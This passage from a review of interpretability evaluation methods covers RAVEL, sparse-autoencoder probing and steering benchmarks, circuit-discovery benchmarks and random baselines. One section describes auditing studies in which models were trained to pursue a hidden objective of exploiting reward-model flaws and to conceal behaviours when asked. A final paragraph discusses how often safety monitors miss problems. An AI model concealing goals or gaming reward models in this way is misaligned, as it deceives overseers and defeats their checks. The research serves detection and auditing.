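2. The experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in the country of", but with Tokyo's value in place of Paris's. If the feature holds the country, the answer changes to "Japan".
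3. The experimenter makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". If the feature holds only the country, the answer is still "French".

*Cause* is how often the targeted answer changes as it should. *Iso* is how often the other answers stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is their average:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of 1, so its overall score is about 0.5. An overall score of about 0.5 is therefore not evidence that a method has found anything.

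Huang and colleagues applied the test to Llama2-7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by training directly on the answers each replacement should produce.

| Method | How it chooses the feature | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | Replaces everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | A classifier picks components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
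| SAE | A classifier picks latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | Trains on answers that should change | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Also trains on answers that should stay | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored slightly lower than an edit that does nothing. Reconstruction error may be part of the reason, because an edit made through an SAE also loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 latents.

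Country and language were particularly hard to separate. None of the five supervised methods did it well, although language and continent were separable. The methods may have failed, or the model may work out a city's language from its country. In that case, editing the model to place Paris in Japan should also make its people speak Japanese, and RAVEL would penalize a correct edit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may not be fully separable in the model. The labels establish that Paris is in France and that its people speak French, but not that the model stores these as two facts.

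### Building a reference dictionary from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference for what a good method can achieve on GPT-2 small's activations. Such a reference is useful when nobody knows whether a perfect score is possible. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this task by hand. By their account, it uses the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two.

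Makelov and colleagues computed a feature for each value of these three attributes. The feature for "Mary" as the recipient is the average activation over all sentences where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all sentences. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they subtract one feature and add another:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Anna}}$$

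They compared the model's answer with the one it gives when they replace the whole activation with one from a real sentence about Anna. The two answers agreed more than 80% of the time. Three features were enough to approximate each activation well, so a sparse, editable dictionary exists for this task, and an SAE that can't do the same has failed to find one.

With SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names, but edits changed the recipient only slightly. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had no clear effect until they changed 32 or more latents, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. In most places, the test was uninformative about the repeated name, because the model's answer usually agreed with the reference even without an edit. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively,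 so better ones may be possible.

Makelov and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the misses, which they call feature occlusion. In one attention head, both names influence the answer, but the SAEs learned latents for the recipient and very few for the repeated name. The recipient's features were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs began to find features for the repeated name. A missing latent therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the property, because SAEs can miss even properties that affect the output.

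### One label per text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a more practical test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They reasoned that if SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should do better when data are scarce or noisy. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on topics from grammaticality to front-page headlines, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B.

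Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner to avoid choosing the best SAE after seeing the results. For each dataset, the practitioner tries five standard methods, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data and reports its AUC on test data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the practitioner's options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not improve average performance with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In separate direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

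A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have passed every test on the English dataset.

The conclusion also depended on the baseline. When probes used only the last token of each text, SAE probes beat standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each latent's maximum over the whole text, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could use the whole text too.

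These results are good evidence against a general advantage for SAE probes, but weaker evidence that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might help a probe only slightly, because an ordinary linear probe can already combine activations in any proportion. In a dataset of grammatical judgements, one of their latents was arguably more accurate than the labels. It responded to many ungrammatical sentences that annotators had marked as correct. The majority vote of three language models differed from the dataset's labels on 25% of a sample. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than logistic regression did.

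*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tests both detection and steering. It takes 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents and uses a language model to write texts with and without each concept. For detection, a method must distinguish the two kinds of text. For steering, it must change the model's activations so that an answer includes the concept, still follows the instruction and remains fluent. Another language model rates each of these three criteria from 0 to 2, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is low if any one rating is low. The reported results are averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

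| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without the network | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

SAEs score poorly at detection when the latent is chosen by its published description, and much of the problem is the description. Choosing the latent with the labelled texts instead raises the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. That is barely above the result for word counts, so these texts can't establish that a latent represents more than vocabulary. Detection was also a poor guide to control, since the linear probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAEs.

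In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because of its descriptions of their latents. They labelled latents with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with those latents came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting. A blanket claim that SAEs can't steer therefore looks too strong. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of latent and tag, after filtering for latents likely to affect the output. AxBench tests whether an SAE can steer toward a concept chosen in advance, which is harder than steering toward the concepts its latents match best.

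### Circuits in real and planted models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make an unusually direct comparison between known and unknown mechanisms in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They ran ten circuit-discovery methods on the Mary-and-John task, both in several ordinary language models and in a model they had trained, in the style of InterpBench, to perform the task with a known circuit.

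For the planted circuit, they could score a method by AUC, based on how well it ranks the circuit's connections above the others. In ordinary models, they used interventions. They kept a share $k$ of the connections and replaced the activations carried by the rest with those from a different sentence. The faithfulness $f(k)$ is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. The score is the average distance from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better:

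$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The table shows five of the ten methods, including three versions of the gradient-based EAP, and a random control.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
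| EAP, activations from another sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the planted circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2 small. It is slow, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that running it on fewer examples may have hurt its results. The method also tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

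The benchmark's other track tests whether a feature plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. For two-digit addition, the variable might be the carry. If the model is adding 17 and 25, and the experimenter replaces the carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, the answer should change from 42 to 32. None of the methods found good evidence of this variable. The best result was 65% for DAS in one layer of Llama-3.1, and results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a way that linear methods can't find. A proposed algorithm is a hypothesis about the model, so a method that doesn't find one of the algorithm's variables may be correct that the model doesn't use it.

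Results were better for multiple-choice questions and for RAVEL's city attributes. This is the average share of replacements with the intended effect in Gemma-2-2B:

| Features | Position of the right choice | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 57% |
| Single neurons | 63% | 53% |
| SAE latents | 51% | 49% |
| Whole activation vector | 44% | 49% |

A mask trained on the intended answers selected which neurons and SAE latents to replace, so poor descriptions of the latents can't explain the SAEs' results. DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions on the test's own objective, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is fairer, and the latents did no better than the neurons.

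### Baselines that are only partly random

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether common scores depend on what an SAE learns. They trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values. With a *frozen decoder*, the directions stay random, but the encoder still learns when to switch latents on. With a *frozen encoder*, the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

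On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best of these baselines came close to a fully trained BatchTopK SAE. It scored 0.88 on automated labelling (the SAE scored 0.90), 0.69 on sparse probing (0.72 for the SAE) and 0.73 on RAVEL (0.72 for the SAE). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The conclusion is a sound warning, but "matched" overstates some of the results. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, with three training runs per SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30, on probing in 21, and on RAVEL in 20. With only three runs, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence of equality. RAVEL was also uninformative in two of the three layers tested, where the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, about the same as an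 edit that does nothing.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine similarity of $c$ with its starting point, the rest of it has a length of $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and training can point that part anywhere perpendicular to the start. At $c = 0.8$, its length is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can align with a real feature about 30 times as strongly as chance would allow. Korznikov and colleagues varied the constraint on layer 12:

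| Minimum similarity to the random start | Length free to learn | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

RAVEL clearly separates the fully trained SAE from the one with random directions. Most of the difference disappears when training can change the directions slightly. This suggests that small learned changes are enough for editing, but it doesn't show that learning is unnecessary. Probing hardly depends on the decoder, which fits Chanin's finding that shuffling an SAE's directions left its probing score intact.

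Makelov and colleagues also compared their SAEs with versions whose decoder directions were random and frozen. The SAEs trained on the task gave much better control than the frozen versions, while those trained on web text did only about as well as the frozen ones. A random baseline can therefore distinguish SAEs on a language model, provided that some SAE succeeds on the test.

The choice of baseline explains at least part of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Klotz and colleagues, who found that agreement with image annotations clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones. Their untrained SAEs were entirely random, and Chanin found that an entirely random SAE also did worse on sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B.

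The scores may also matter. Bird attributes such as a striped breast are more specific than the properties in the probing tests, which include a text's language and a review's sentiment, so they are probably harder to match by chance. However, Klotz and colleagues' match score uses only whether latents are on or off, which an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn. Testing such an SAE on bird annotations, where it might also do well, would show how much of the difference comes from the baseline. There is less evidence for an inherent difference between images and text. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP only by looking at example images. Some trained latents in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two were ambiguous.

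### Auditing a model with a planted behaviour

Testing a method on facts and task variables gives little evidence that it can find what safety researchers most want to find, such as a goal that a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had only encountered in the documents, which suggests that it learned a general objective rather than separate habits.

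Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The successful teams combined several techniques, including SAEs and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't validate any one of them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) made this kind of test repeatable with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and does not reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a given set of tools. Tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not always help the agent identify the hidden behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

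In these experiments, the researchers know which behaviour they trained and can confirm it by prompting the model, but they don't know how the model represents it internally. A tendency to flatter could depend on a single direction, on many narrow rules, or on a change spread over most layers. The researchers can therefore check an auditor's final answer, but not the claim that a particular latent represents the hidden objective. The difference between training on documents and training on demonstrations suggests that the method of planting a behaviour matters. A behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be harder to find than either kind of planted behaviour, or it may leave different traces.

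### What carries over from known cases

When a method fails an easy test, that result seems the safest to generalize, provided that the real problem is at least as hard and nothing peculiar to the test handicapped the method. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with photographic backgrounds, attribution methods generally did worse as the images became more realistic, which supports the inference for those methods. Exact patching, however, failed on a planted circuit and then did best on GPT-2 small. A failure is more convincing when its cause is known and also applies to the real model. For example, Grad-CAM's misplaced attributions follow from its formula, so they should appear in any network where the relevant gradients vary across the image.

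Trusting a method because it succeeded on a known case requires the stronger assumption that the known case contains every difficulty that matters in the real one. The evidence is mostly against this. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features in Korznikov and colleagues' simplest synthetic data, but on Gemma-2-2B they had no clear advantage over their partly frozen versions. SAEs reconstructed most of an Othello board, but those tested in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark did no better than neurons. Success shows that a method can work under some conditions, which is a reason to try it on a language model but not to trust its output there.

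A ranking can carry over from one model to another even if the scores change, as long as the methods stay in the same order. For the ten circuit-discovery methods, the rank correlation between the planted model and GPT-2 small is about zero, mainly because of exact patching. It is about 0.65 between the planted model and Qwen-2.5, and about 0.47 between the two ordinary models. The planted model therefore predicted the ranking on Qwen-2.5 no worse than GPT-2 small did, though ten methods and one task are too few to establish much. Rankings from different planted models can also conflict. In Gupta and colleagues' networks, plain EAP did much worse than ACDC, which intervenes on connections directly, but in the network that Mueller and colleagues trained, it did far better than exact patching, which also intervenes directly. A ranking also applies only to the claim being tested, as the probes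 in AxBench show.

The meaning of a particular score is even harder to transfer. An AUC of 0.8 implies the same error rate in a language model as in a benchmark only if the relation between score and truth is the same in both. Chanin's audit of SAEBench found that this relation could change when only the frequency of the synthetic features changed. RAVEL scores for the same kind of SAE fell from 0.72 to 0.51 between two layers of one model. A reference built on the same activations, as in Makelov and colleagues' study, helps by showing what score is achievable on those activations, but it requires labels for the property in question.

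Safety monitoring depends on this kind of calibration because an operator has to know how many problems a monitor will miss. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) calls tools that translate a model's activations into text promising, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Researchers can use planted behaviours to show that a tool misses things, but they can't use them to estimate its miss rate for behaviours that arise on their own unless the planted ones are a representative sample, which nobody knows how to draw.

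Controls carry over best, because a researcher can run them again on the model of interest. A control only has to remove the property being tested and leave the other ways to score well in place. Random networks, word counts, stronger probes and edits that do nothing have each changed how researchers should interpret a result, in domains as different as proteins and news headlines. Only the procedure carries over, so researchers still need to compare trained and untrained SAEs on a language model, even though the trained ones did better on bird photographs. The partly frozen SAEs also show that a fully random baseline may be too easy to beat.
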